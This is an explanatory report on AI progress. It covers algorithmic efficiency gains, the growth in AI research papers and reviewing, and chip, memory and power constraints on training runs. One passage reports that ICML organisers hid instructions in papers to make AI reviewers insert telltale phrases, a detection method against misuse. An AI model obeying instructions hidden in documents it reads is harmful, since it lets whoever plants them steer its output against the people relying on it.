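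They also compared the modern transformer with an *LSTM* (long short-term memory network), the leading design before the transformer appeared in 2017. An LSTM reads text in order and carries a running memory forward, while a transformer can compare all the words in a passage directly. Together, the changes from the LSTM to the modern transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain. Adding published estimates for changes they didn't test, such as better data, raises this to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

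### Why the gain depends on the size of the run

The missing factor could come from inventions that help big runs more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a power law to each design, with an error floor of 1.9 for all of them. Above that floor, error fell with training compute C as C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, C^(−0.089) for an early transformer and C^(−0.093) for a modern one. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounted for most of the change in the exponent, and component changes since 2017 added little. The modern transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at a high error and 29-fold at a lower one.

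A worked example with their published fits shows how much this matters. Above the floor,

*LSTM error = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)*

*early transformer error = 74.9 × C^(−0.089)*

Suppose a developer trains an early transformer with compute *C*. Setting the two models' errors equal gives the compute an LSTM would have needed for the same result. Dividing that by *C* gives the transformer's efficiency gain, about 0.000077 × C^0.328.

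| Transformer's training compute | Error above the floor | LSTM's compute for the same error | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 2.82 | 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP | 14× |
| 10^19 FLOP | 1.53 | 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP | 130× |
| 10^22 FLOP | 0.83 | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 1,300× |

The transformer is the same in every row. Each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles its advantage, so a student with one chip gains much less from it than a company with a data centre. Only the first row is within the range of the experiments, and the other two are extrapolations.

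The second scale-dependent improvement is a better division of compute between model size and amount of training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into size. Under their rule, ten times the compute means 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each, a rule called *Chinchilla scaling* after the model they trained with it. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching to the newer rule saves almost no compute at 10^19 FLOP, but cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and about 18 at 10^24 FLOP. They assume that developers had followed the older rule, which is unclear for many models.

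The paper uses 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the typical compute of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the switch to transformers improves efficiency 352-fold, the rebalancing 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold. Multiplying the unrounded factors gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. The first two gains, which depend on the amount of compute, make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Overall efficiency rose about 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold in the 2024 study, and the two studies' totals still differ by a factor of 6.5. For a run of only 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be as small as 20-fold.

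### How bigger runs raise efficiency

These results mean that part of what researchers have measured as software progress depended on growing hardware. Gundlach and colleagues use a trend in which the compute of notable models rises 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM in the worked example grows by a factor of 4.1^0.328, or about 1.6, each year even if nobody invents anything, and by a factor of 16 over six years.

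Measured efficiency therefore depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of *mixture-of-experts* transformers, which use only some of their parameters for each word. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year as training runs get bigger. Compared with an ordinary transformer, they stay twice as efficient, so the growth rate is zero. Developers who already use transformers can't get the gain from replacing LSTMs a second time.

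Bigger runs thus raise measured efficiency, which links two factors of the accounting identity. Suppose measured efficiency triples every year, and a factor of 1.6 comes from using the same methods at a larger scale. If training compute stopped growing, efficiency would rise only about 1.9-fold a year (3/1.6), and less if research also needs growing compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also notes that compute and algorithms are interchangeable only if an algorithmic improvement helps equally at every scale, and calls for estimates at several scales.

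However, hardware growth accounts for only part of the 88%: the increase from one row of the table to the next. The invention of the transformer also contributed. At 10^19 FLOP, it would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of 130 even if no run had ever been larger.

The size of the effect is also very uncertain, because the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Varying the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by up to 25% in either direction gives a total gain of 485- to 35,860-fold, even with the measured error at 10^16 FLOP held fixed. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the total in these tests. A better-tuned LSTM could narrow the gap, and few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs well.

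Other work suggests that scale matters even more. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with compute. Their estimates differ widely, with one finding a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. Gundlach and colleagues instead assume a constant twofold gain.

Better data is the main rival explanation. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of the measured gain comes from data, although he thinks new designs and reinforcement learning contribute more than before. Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effect of data. Patel and Han (2026) tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, trained small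 models on the combinations, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 FLOP, newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain.

Together, the changes improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. This is far less than 12 × 3.7 = 44, so these gains overlap too. The annual rate is also well below the usual 3-fold, which fits the idea that small runs miss much of the benefit. Still, it shows that efficiency can improve considerably at a fixed, modest scale. Epoch AI adds that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

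Large models may benefit less from careful selection of text. Patel and Han think small models need carefully selected text because they have little capacity to spare, and Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but did harm at high compute. A 12-fold gain from data at 10^19 FLOP may therefore be much smaller at the frontier. Nobody seems to have run the experiments on designs or data anywhere near the scale of a leading model.

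### Gains after pre-training

Most of these figures leave out much of what developers do after pre-training, because developers rarely publish how much compute that work takes. Epoch AI has collected the few estimates that exist, in which individual techniques for improving a finished model usually helped as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30 would have. Anthropic puts post-training overall at 3-fold a year, but calls the figure informal and does not explain it.

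The biggest recent gain came from reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason at length. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that matching early reasoning models on maths and science tests without this technique would have required about ten times the training compute. However, a reasoning model produces much more text for each answer, so some of the computation moves from training to inference, and a measure that counts only training compute overstates the saving. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models on arithmetic and algorithmic problems and found that larger models could solve harder problems, but found no strong evidence that they used their reasoning more efficiently.

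Reinforcement learning may also depend on scale. A model that never succeeds gets no rewards to learn from. According to Forethought, studies find that small models stop improving at a much lower level than larger ones. Forethought considers this dependence likely but not proven, because no one has measured the gain from reinforcement learning at different amounts of compute, the way Gundlach and colleagues did for pre-training.

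*Distillation* trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of BERT, the language model it imitated, with 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute needed to train BERT in the first place. Distillation reproduces an existing ability with little additional compute, which helps explain Scher's high figures. It helps much less in building the most capable model in the world, although Epoch AI suspects that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5.

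### Falling prices for the same ability

The price of using a model with a given ability has fallen even faster than these efficiency estimates suggest. Cottier and colleagues found in 2025 that it fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. But *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that better algorithms account for only about a 3-fold fall a year, an estimate from *Price of Progress*, another paper by Gundlach and colleagues. They looked only at open models, to control for competition, and then divided out the falling price of hardware.

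The two results can both be right, because prices depend on much more than algorithms. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing, costs fall about 4.5-fold a year. The slowest price decline that Cottier and colleagues found was 9-fold, twice that. For a 900-fold decline, other causes would have to account for a factor of 200.

Some of the remainder comes from companies accepting lower profit margins, and some from spending more on training to make inference cheaper. A developer can train a smaller model on far more text than would be efficient if training were the only cost. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute saves about a factor of 10 at inference. This lowers the price of each answer but makes training more expensive, so the progress measured by a price index is partly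 a shift in costs.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* concludes that, excluding hardware gains, efficiency improves at a similar rate in inference and pre-training. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also finds the two rates similar, but cites a higher figure for training, about 6-fold a year. The data on inference cover only a few years, compared with a decade for training.

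## Does the growing number of research papers speed progress up?

Many gains in algorithmic efficiency came from methods first published in research papers, such as the transformer and Chinchilla scaling. If more papers bring more methods like these, growth in the number of papers should speed up AI progress. But how fast that number is growing depends heavily on which papers one counts.

### Counting AI papers

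Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about 102,000 AI papers for 2013 and 258,000 for 2024. The number grew by about 9% a year over that period, slowing to 6.3% in 2024. The count covers English-language computer science papers in OpenAlex, an open research database. A program identifies the AI papers from information such as their titles and abstracts.

An older measurement, in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn and colleagues, 2022), gives a much faster rate. It covers four categories of arXiv, a site where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. The number of new papers per month doubled roughly every 23 months, which is 44% growth a year. Part of that growth may come from researchers who used to publish only in journals and started posting on arXiv. Krenn and colleagues worried that researchers could no longer keep up, so they built a network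 of 64,000 concepts, linked those that had appeared together in papers, and trained programs to predict the next links.

In machine learning, conferences matter as much as journals, and the three main ones are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. NeurIPS (2025) reports accepting 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions. ICML (2026) reports 24,661 submissions, about twice the previous year's 12,107. The earlier ICML figures come from a forum post, *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?* (2025), and the ICLR figures come from another, *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm* (root, 2025).

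| Series | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers in computer science | 102,000 (2013) | 258,000 (2024) | 9% |
| arXiv, four categories | – | – | 44% (as of 2022) |
| NeurIPS submissions | 9,467 (2020) | 21,575 (2025) | 18% |
| ICML submissions | 5,513 (2021) | 24,661 (2026) | 35% |
| ICLR submissions | 11,672 (2025) | 19,797 (2026) | 70% |

Adding up the conference figures would count some papers more than once, because authors often send a rejected paper to the next conference. The counting rules also differ slightly. ICML's 2025 figure leaves out papers that the organisers rejected without review, but its 2026 figure may include them.

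A broad definition of AI makes the total much larger. By Stanford HAI's definition, AI accounts for 41% of all computer science papers. Only about 34,000 of the 258,000 AI papers are labelled "generative AI", compared with 118,000 for computer vision (a paper can have several labels). Counting papers from other sciences would raise the total further. The United Nations University (UNU) reports that AI-related papers in the natural sciences grew 26% in 2025 and now make up 5.8–8.8% of research output. A chemist who uses an existing model to screen molecules may add to that count without improving AI.

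### What economists expect from more research

Economists often model the production of ideas with an equation like this one:

*new ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ*

*L* is the number of researchers, *A* is the stock of ideas they already have, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. λ is below 1 if some of their work overlaps, as when two teams develop the same trick and add only one idea between them. The exponent φ captures the effect of past ideas. It is positive if old ideas help researchers find new ones, and negative if researchers find the easy ideas first and leave the hard ones.

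Progress usually means proportional growth, such as a doubling of efficiency. Dividing the equation by *A* gives the growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(φ−1). If φ is below 1, growth slows as ideas accumulate unless the number of researchers keeps rising. This can happen even when old ideas help researchers find new ones, if φ is between 0 and 1.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues use a simpler version, in which growth equals the effective number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. Across a range of industries, products and firms, they found that research effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years. Maintaining that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, which means their productivity halved about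 every 11 years over roughly 45 years. For the American economy as a whole, Warsh, in *The great productivity stagnation*, quotes their estimate of a halving every 13 years.

Suppose 1,000 researchers work on training methods, and each adds 0.1 percentage points to the annual growth of algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency then grows 100% a year, which means it doubles every year. If the number of researchers later rises to 2,000 but each adds only 0.05 points, efficiency still doubles every year. If each researcher writes two papers a year, the number of papers published annually has risen from 2,000 to 4,000, but progress is no faster.

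The extra researchers are still necessary, because growth would have fallen to 50% a year if their number had stayed at 1,000. Duplication raises the number required. With λ = 0.75, chosen only for illustration, doubling the researchers multiplies their effective number by 2^0.75, or 1.68, and growth falls to 84% a year. Keeping the old pace would take about 2,520 researchers. So the number of papers can rise while progress holds steady or even slows. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation*, an essay on Bloom and colleagues' work, stresses that falling productivity does not by itself mean growth must stop.

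AI may follow the same pattern, but the paper counts are too inconsistent to measure it. If algorithmic efficiency grew at a constant annual rate for a decade, productivity per paper must have fallen as fast as the number of papers rose. The decline would be 2.3-fold at Stanford HAI's growth rate of 9% a year and 37-fold at the arXiv rate. Both figures also treat papers as the only input, although researchers had far more computing power for experiments at the end of the decade than at the start.

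### Can a field have too many papers?

Duplication makes extra papers less useful, and *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) argues that they can also do harm. Readers with too much to read fall back on famous work and judge each new paper by how it relates to that work, so authors have good reason to stay close to it. New ideas also compete for attention, and too many arriving at once may prevent any of them from spreading through the whole field.

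The study tested this on 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects. It compared large subjects with small ones, and years when a subject produced many papers with years when it produced few. As a subject grew, its list of most-cited papers changed less. In a year with 1,000 papers, the ranking of the top 50 had a correlation of 0.25 with the next year's ranking, compared with 0.74 in a year with 100,000. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the subject produced 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it produced 100,000. The least-cited half's share of citations fell from 43.7% to slightly above 20%.

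They also measured *disruption*. A paper is disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without citing the work it built on, as if it had replaced that work.

| Papers published in the field that year | Share that are disruptive | Share in the top 5% for disruption |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% |

AI is one of the ten largest subjects in Chu and Evans's data, so these results should apply to it. But the study is observational, and they say they cannot rule out other causes. Their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* discusses the most obvious one, the age of a field. A young field may try many approaches and then settle on a fruitful one, which attracts new researchers and concentrates citations. Field size still had a significant effect after they accounted for the passage of time, but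 that does not rule out every explanation of this kind.

Citations also measure attention rather than progress. If every paper on language models cites the transformer, the list of most-cited papers will hardly change, however much the models improve. AI researchers can also test many ideas quickly by running the code. A blog post about the study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), finds the study's hypothesis very plausible but makes an exception for tools that a small laboratory can easily check, such as deep learning.

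One of Chu and Evans's own results is consistent with that exception. Among papers from 1980 that reached the most-cited 0.1% of their field, the median paper took nine years to get there in a field with 1,000 papers a year, and less than a year in a field with 100,000. Large fields can evidently adopt something quickly once everyone notices it. When the transformer replaced the LSTM, the field was already publishing over 100,000 papers a year by Stanford HAI's count.

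### The case for volume

The simplest argument that more papers speed up progress is that each paper is another attempt at a major advance. If each paper has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing one, a field that publishes 100,000 papers a year has a 63% chance of at least one major advance that year, and a field that publishes 258,000 has a 92% chance. This assumes that the attempts are independent. If thousands of authors try small variations on the same method, the number of independent attempts is much lower.

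How much the extra papers help also depends on how unequal ideas are in value. If their value followed a bell curve, the best of 258,000 ideas would be only slightly better than the best of 100,000 (4.6 standard deviations above average, compared with 4.4). If a few ideas are far more valuable than the rest, the best one improves much more. For example, under a power law in which ideas ten times as valuable are ten times as rare, the best of 258,000 would typically be 2.6 times as valuable as the best of 100,000. A few methods account for most of the efficiency gain, which suggests that ideas are very unequal and that extra papers therefore help more. It also makes the number of papers a poor predictor of progress in any particular year, since that progress depends almost entirely on whether the year's papers include one of the rare big ideas.

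Papers also spread methods. An engineer who reads about a better optimiser can use it the same week without rediscovering it. But engineers benefit only from the papers they find and trust, and the good ones are harder to find as the number of papers grows.

The strongest argument for publishing many papers may be that writing them trains researchers. A student whose paper nobody cites has still learned to run experiments, and may later do something important at a company. The number of people in the field has clearly grown, with ICML attendance rising from 2,429 in 2017 to 22,789 in 2026, including online attendees. If training is the main benefit, though, progress depends on skilled people, and papers are a by-product of training them.

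### Who writes the papers and who builds the models

Universities write most AI papers but build few of the notable models. According to Stanford HAI, universities produced 68% of AI papers in 2024 and companies produced 11.5%. In 2025, companies built 87 of the 95 models on Epoch AI's list of notable models, and universities built one by themselves.

There is a similar mismatch between countries. China accounted for 17.8% of AI papers in 2024 and the United States for 7.3%, but in 2025 American organisations produced 50 notable models and Chinese ones 30. (The shares are rough because the database has no country for 39% of the papers.) Both comparisons show that publishing a lot is not enough to produce leading models, which also take a great deal of computing power. Papers can still be useful to those who build the models, because a company can read a university's papers and an American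 developer can use a Chinese method.

Meanwhile, the leading companies are disclosing less about their work. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open training code as without any. In 2025, developers withheld the code for 80 of the 95 notable models and made it fully open for 4. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the size, training data and training time of several of their largest models. These figures don't prove that the companies write fewer papers, since they count models. But if a company finds a better training method and keeps it secret, progress speeds up without any increase in the number of papers.

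### AI-written papers and overloaded reviewers

The number of papers can also rise without any increase in research, because language models make papers easier to write. ICML's submissions grew 28% in 2025 and 104% in 2026. The number of researchers is unlikely to have doubled in a year, so many probably submitted more papers than before. Language models are a plausible reason, but we can't tell from the submission figures alone how much of the increase they caused.

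More direct evidence comes from the section of NeurIPS for position papers, which argue for a point of view. NeurIPS (2026) required humans to write substantially all of the text in these papers and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. For 123 submissions, 12.7% of the total, the organisers asked for evidence that the authors had done the work themselves. A request for evidence does not prove that AI wrote the paper, and position papers may be easier to generate than experimental ones.

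Reviewers use language models too. Pangram Labs, which detects AI-written text, examined 75,800 reviews of 19,490 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and estimated that AI had written 21% of the reviews entirely, according to 24 Chasa's *Скандал в света на ИИ*, a Bulgarian news report on a story in *Nature*. The figure is uncertain because detectors make mistakes. A Pangram researcher said these reviews tended to give higher scores.

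ICML's organisers used a method that was harder to dispute, hiding instructions in the papers they sent out that told any AI reading them to include certain phrases in its review. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that they caught about 2% of authors and rejected their papers. *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a critical blog post, adds that the penalty applied only to reviewers under a rule against using AI, while others could use it within limits. The organisers checked about 800 suspicious reviews by hand and rejected around 500 papers. The method could only catch reviewers who gave the whole file to an AI, so it probably missed many others.

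The underlying problem is that submissions grow much faster than the number of good reviewers, as Su and Su acknowledge on ICML's behalf in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*. Pangram's figures imply nearly four reviews per paper. At that rate, ICML's 2026 submissions would have required about 96,000 reviews, roughly twice as many as in 2025.

The number of accepted papers has grown almost exactly in step with submissions, so it may be no safer a measure of progress. ICML accepted 26.9% of submissions in 2025 and 26.6% in 2026, when it had twice as many. The average quality may have stayed the same, or reviewers may compare papers with one another and pass the best quarter, whatever the overall standard. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), by the NeurIPS organisers, denies that lack of space decided which papers were accepted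 and says the total stayed comfortably below what the venue could hold. That rules out a quota set by the size of the venue, but reviewers may still judge papers relative to one another. *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* calls the accepted papers a random subset, which is an exaggeration if reviewers can recognise at least the best and worst work.

### Cause, consequence or weak indicator?

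Some published methods clearly save computing power, but there is much less evidence that the number of papers matters. In 2024, growth in AI papers slowed to 6.3%, yet the first reasoning models began a faster rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index that year. One year is weak evidence, because a paper may take several years to influence a leading model, but slower growth in papers alongside faster progress is hard to reconcile with a strong link between the two.

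Some of the growth in papers is better explained as a result of progress than as a cause of it. Scientists in other fields write about AI because it has become useful to them, and language models now help authors write faster. Funding probably also increases the number of papers, because it pays for students and researchers who publish. None of these paper counts separates the effect of funding from that of the field's success.

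The number of papers is therefore a weak indicator of research input, and probably weaker now than ten years ago. The number of skilled researchers and the computing power they have for experiments would be better measures. In a downturn, companies could cut the chips available for experiments while cheap writing tools kept the number of papers rising.

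## Could chips, memory or electricity run short?

However much money a developer has, it can't train a bigger model until someone has made the chips, installed them in a building and connected the building to a power supply. Chips, buildings and power can all run short, but a shortage doesn't necessarily slow AI down. If memory triples in price and AI companies outbid phone makers for it, AI becomes more expensive but keeps growing. Growth stops when AI companies have nobody left to outbid and new factories or power lines take years to build, so spending more no longer gets them more supply.

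### From wafers to servers

An AI chip begins as part of a silicon wafer, on which a factory, or *fab*, prints circuits. TSMC's fabs still make every leading AI chip, according to an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026).

A new fab takes TSMC roughly a year and a half or more. In October 2026 the company announced an extra one in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, which should start mass production in the first half of 2028. Its second fab in Arizona is built, but TSMC is still installing the machines and expects to start production in the third quarter of 2027. Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026), a Chinese report on TSMC's earnings call, says the company has nearly 25 projects under way. 聯合新聞網 reports that capacity for TSMC's newest chips, the 2-nanometre generation, should more than double in 2027.

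TSMC alone decides how fast to expand, and it would have idle factories if AI demand fell. It plans capital expenditure of $60–64 billion in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). That is less than a tenth of what the four largest hyperscalers plan to spend. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) describes TSMC as increasingly open about its bargaining power. One customer, Elon Musk's Terafab project, wants to build its own fab. TSMC is discussing whether it could use that capacity, but insists on running any such plant itself.

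A shortage of wafers would at first mainly raise prices. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the two million H100 chips expected that year would take up only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that generation of chips. Phone makers used much of the rest, and Nvidia's profit margins are high enough for it to outbid them.

The next component is *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory beside the processor that feed it data quickly. HBM is a special form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and memory makers use the same wafer capacity for both. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make about 90% of the world's DRAM, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026). SK Hynix is building a $13 billion plant, but it will not start operating until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce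 SK Hynix* (2026).

*Advanced packaging* then joins the processor and its memory into a single unit. TSMC leads here too, with its CoWoS process. Packaging requires complex equipment from many suppliers and specially trained staff, but its capacity can grow faster than wafer or memory production. TSMC could package about 14,000–15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, and Epoch AI expected 33,000–35,000 a month by the end of 2024. Intel's competing method, EMIB, gives customers some choice.

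Server makers such as Dell assemble the finished chips into machines, and an AI server needs ordinary DRAM as well as HBM. Gerke reports in *Dell warnt vor verschärfter Speicherkrise* that Dell has about $95 billion of orders for AI servers that it cannot fill promptly because memory is short.

### The memory shortage

The contract price of a standard 16-gigabit memory chip rose from about $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to Sözcü's *Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar* (2026), a Turkish news report. So far, this has hurt other buyers more than AI companies. PC shipments have fallen, and Micron has stopped selling directly to consumers so that it can supply data centres.

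Memory companies disagree about when the shortage will end. SK Hynix's chief executive expects 2027 to be the worst year and the shortage to last until 2030, according to *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage* (Roach, 2026). Micron's chief executive expects supply to be much tighter in both 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. The head of Team Group, a smaller Taiwanese company, expects the worst to be over by mid-2027 and supply to match demand no earlier than late 2028. All three companies sell memory, so they benefit if worried customers sign long contracts early.

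Team Group's chief also warns that "even money can't buy goods", as Herbst (2026) puts it in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*. This may well be true for small buyers. SK Hynix has already committed more than half of its planned output for 2027 and 2028 under long-term agreements, and memory makers have good reason to serve their biggest customers first. Companies that build huge data centres are therefore in a much better position than laptop makers.

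AI companies can't keep increasing their memory supply by taking it from other buyers. Engadget reports that AI data centres will use roughly 70% of the world's DRAM in 2026. Taking the remaining 30% would give them only about 43% more (30/70). After that, their supply could grow only as fast as total production.

The same problem affects HBM. A Samsung executive said HBM could account for nearly 30% of DRAM production in 2027, up from 20% in 2026, and some expect almost 40% by 2029. The growing share alone would increase HBM output 1.5-fold in 2027, but only about 1.15-fold a year in 2028 and 2029.

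Suppose, as an illustration, that total DRAM production also grows 20% a year, each AI chip needs as much memory as before, and chips become 1.41 times as fast every year. If HBM is the only limit, then:

| Period | Growth in HBM output | Growth in computing power sold |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.8× | 2.5× |
| 2028 and 2029, per year | 1.4× | 2.0× |

Sales of computing power could therefore keep growing at their recent rate of 2.5-fold a year in 2027, even though it may be the worst year for PC buyers. Growth would slow afterwards but still be fast. Growth could be slower than this because newer AI chips usually carry more memory than the ones they replace.

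New memory plants should eventually end the shortage, but their owners must decide years in advance how much to build. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) points to a risk of overcapacity later, which gives memory makers a reason to build less than AI companies want.

### Sites, grid connections and power stations

AI data centres need far more electricity in one place than most other buildings. In 2024 the head of NextEra, the largest American utility, said that sites for 1-gigawatt data centres existed but finding one for 5 gigawatts would be hard. Northern Virginia's nearly 300 data centres together had about 5 gigawatts of capacity at the time. Outside suppliers can also deliver buildings late, as Microsoft's did in 2026, and such delays hurt lenders who rely on the rent.

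Electricity is cheap compared with the chips that use it. Powering an H100 and its cooling and supporting equipment for a year costs about $1,300 at the typical electricity price given by Epoch AI, while the chip costs roughly $30,000.

Even building a new power station costs much less than the chips it would run. A gas plant costs about $900 per kilowatt, or an estimated $2,500 with equipment to capture its carbon emissions, while the chips that use a kilowatt cost about $17,000. Power will become a larger part of the total cost as computing gets cheaper, but Epoch AI expected the power for a training run in 2030 to cost only about 40% as much as the chips.

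Time is a bigger obstacle than cost. These are Epoch AI's American figures from 2024:

| What is needed | Typical time | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Gas or solar plant | Under 2 years | Power companies or the developer |
| Large transformer | Up to 2 years | Equipment makers |
| Power station above 3 gigawatts | About 5 years | Power companies |
| Grid connection for a new power plant | About 5 years | Grid operators |
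| Transmission line | About 10 years | Utilities and regulators |

A company can thus build a gas plant in two years and then wait several more to connect it to the grid. A plant that supplies only the data centre next to it avoids this wait, which makes on-site generation attractive. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* mentions off-grid gas and solar panels with batteries as ways to add power quickly. Gas plants still need pipelines, which NextEra's head considered a possible obstacle.

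Developers can also buy power from an existing plant next door, but other customers have usually reserved most of it, and these deals can meet opposition. Amazon arranged to take up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant beside its Pennsylvania campus. Two utilities tried to limit it to the 300 megawatts it was already buying, arguing that the deal let Amazon avoid paying its share of grid costs.

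Local opposition and slow permits do the most damage when they affect shared infrastructure. A town that refuses a data centre delays one developer, who may have to build elsewhere, while a region that blocks a transmission line or gas pipeline delays every site that depends on it. Epoch AI says transmission lines often run into political difficulties, but thinks strong government support could ease such constraints.

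The United States has added power quickly before, building a net 250 gigawatts of gas power from 2000 to 2010, or 25 gigawatts a year. A shortage of electricity is therefore more likely to delay particular sites than to stop growth nationwide, at least until AI needs about 100 gigawatts more power. Beyond that, Epoch AI thinks adding power would take an unprecedented effort.

### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

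In 2024 Epoch AI used these constraints to forecast the largest training run that would be technically possible by 2030. It estimated each supply cautiously and subtracted what other users would need.

For electricity, Epoch AI started from about 40 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity. At 15% growth a year, that would become about 90 gigawatts in 2030. Other uses would take 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. Epoch AI assumed that the leading company would have a third of the AI capacity and could use 80% of its share for a single training run, or about 8 gigawatts. Varying the assumptions gave a range of 2 to 45 gigawatts.

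| Constraint | Supply for the largest run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power at several American sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Delays in communication between chips | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Data, the fourth constraint, was the most uncertain. Given all four constraints, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Power was likely to become the tightest limit, followed by chips. Epoch AI left open whether anyone would pay for the hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of hardware such a run would need.

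Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published a year later, extends current trends instead of looking for the highest feasible figure, and arrives at about 10^29 FLOP. It also finds no physical obstacle that would clearly stop the trend before 2030, and calls investment the largest uncertainty.

The two forecasts differ more on electricity. The 2024 study estimated that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 6 gigawatts, while *AI in 2030* projects 10 gigawatts for half as much computation. One likely reason is that the earlier study assumed runs would become three times as long by 2030, while *AI in 2030* cites reports that they had settled at about two months. Doing the same computation in less time requires more chips running at once, and therefore more power.

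### What a 5-gigawatt site could do

A simple calculation shows how chips, power and time determine the size of a run. Suppose a site has 5 gigawatts and each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, needs 2 kilowatts. The site can then hold

*5,000,000 kW / 2 kW = 2.5 million chips.*

Let each chip perform 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second at its rated speed, about right for Nvidia's Blackwell generation with 16-bit numbers. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 35% of that. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run performs

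*2.5 × 10^6 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10^6 = 1.7 × 10^28 FLOP.*

This is 34 times the compute of Grok 4, the largest run with a public estimate. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, one will reach this size in autumn 2027.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the same 5 gigawatts could support about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 12 times as much. It assumed a training run of over 300 days, which accounts for a factor of three, and 8-bit numbers, which account for another factor of two. Most of the remaining twofold difference comes from the more efficient chips it expected by 2030. A developer can therefore partly make up for a shortage of electricity with longer runs or better chips.

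### Why more chips eventually stop helping

The number of chips that can usefully work on one model is also limited. Training proceeds in steps. In each step, the chips must process a *batch* of text, pool their results and adjust the model before they can start the next step. With more chips, each does a smaller piece of the work and spends more of its time exchanging data.

Most of the work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables with *d* rows and *d* columns takes about 2*d*^3 operations, but the chip moves only about 3*d*^2 numbers in and out of memory. When *d* is 12,000, the chip performs 8,000 operations for every number it moves. If developers split the work into tables with a tenth as many rows and columns, the chip performs only 800. If the tables are small enough, the chip finishes its arithmetic before the next numbers arrive.

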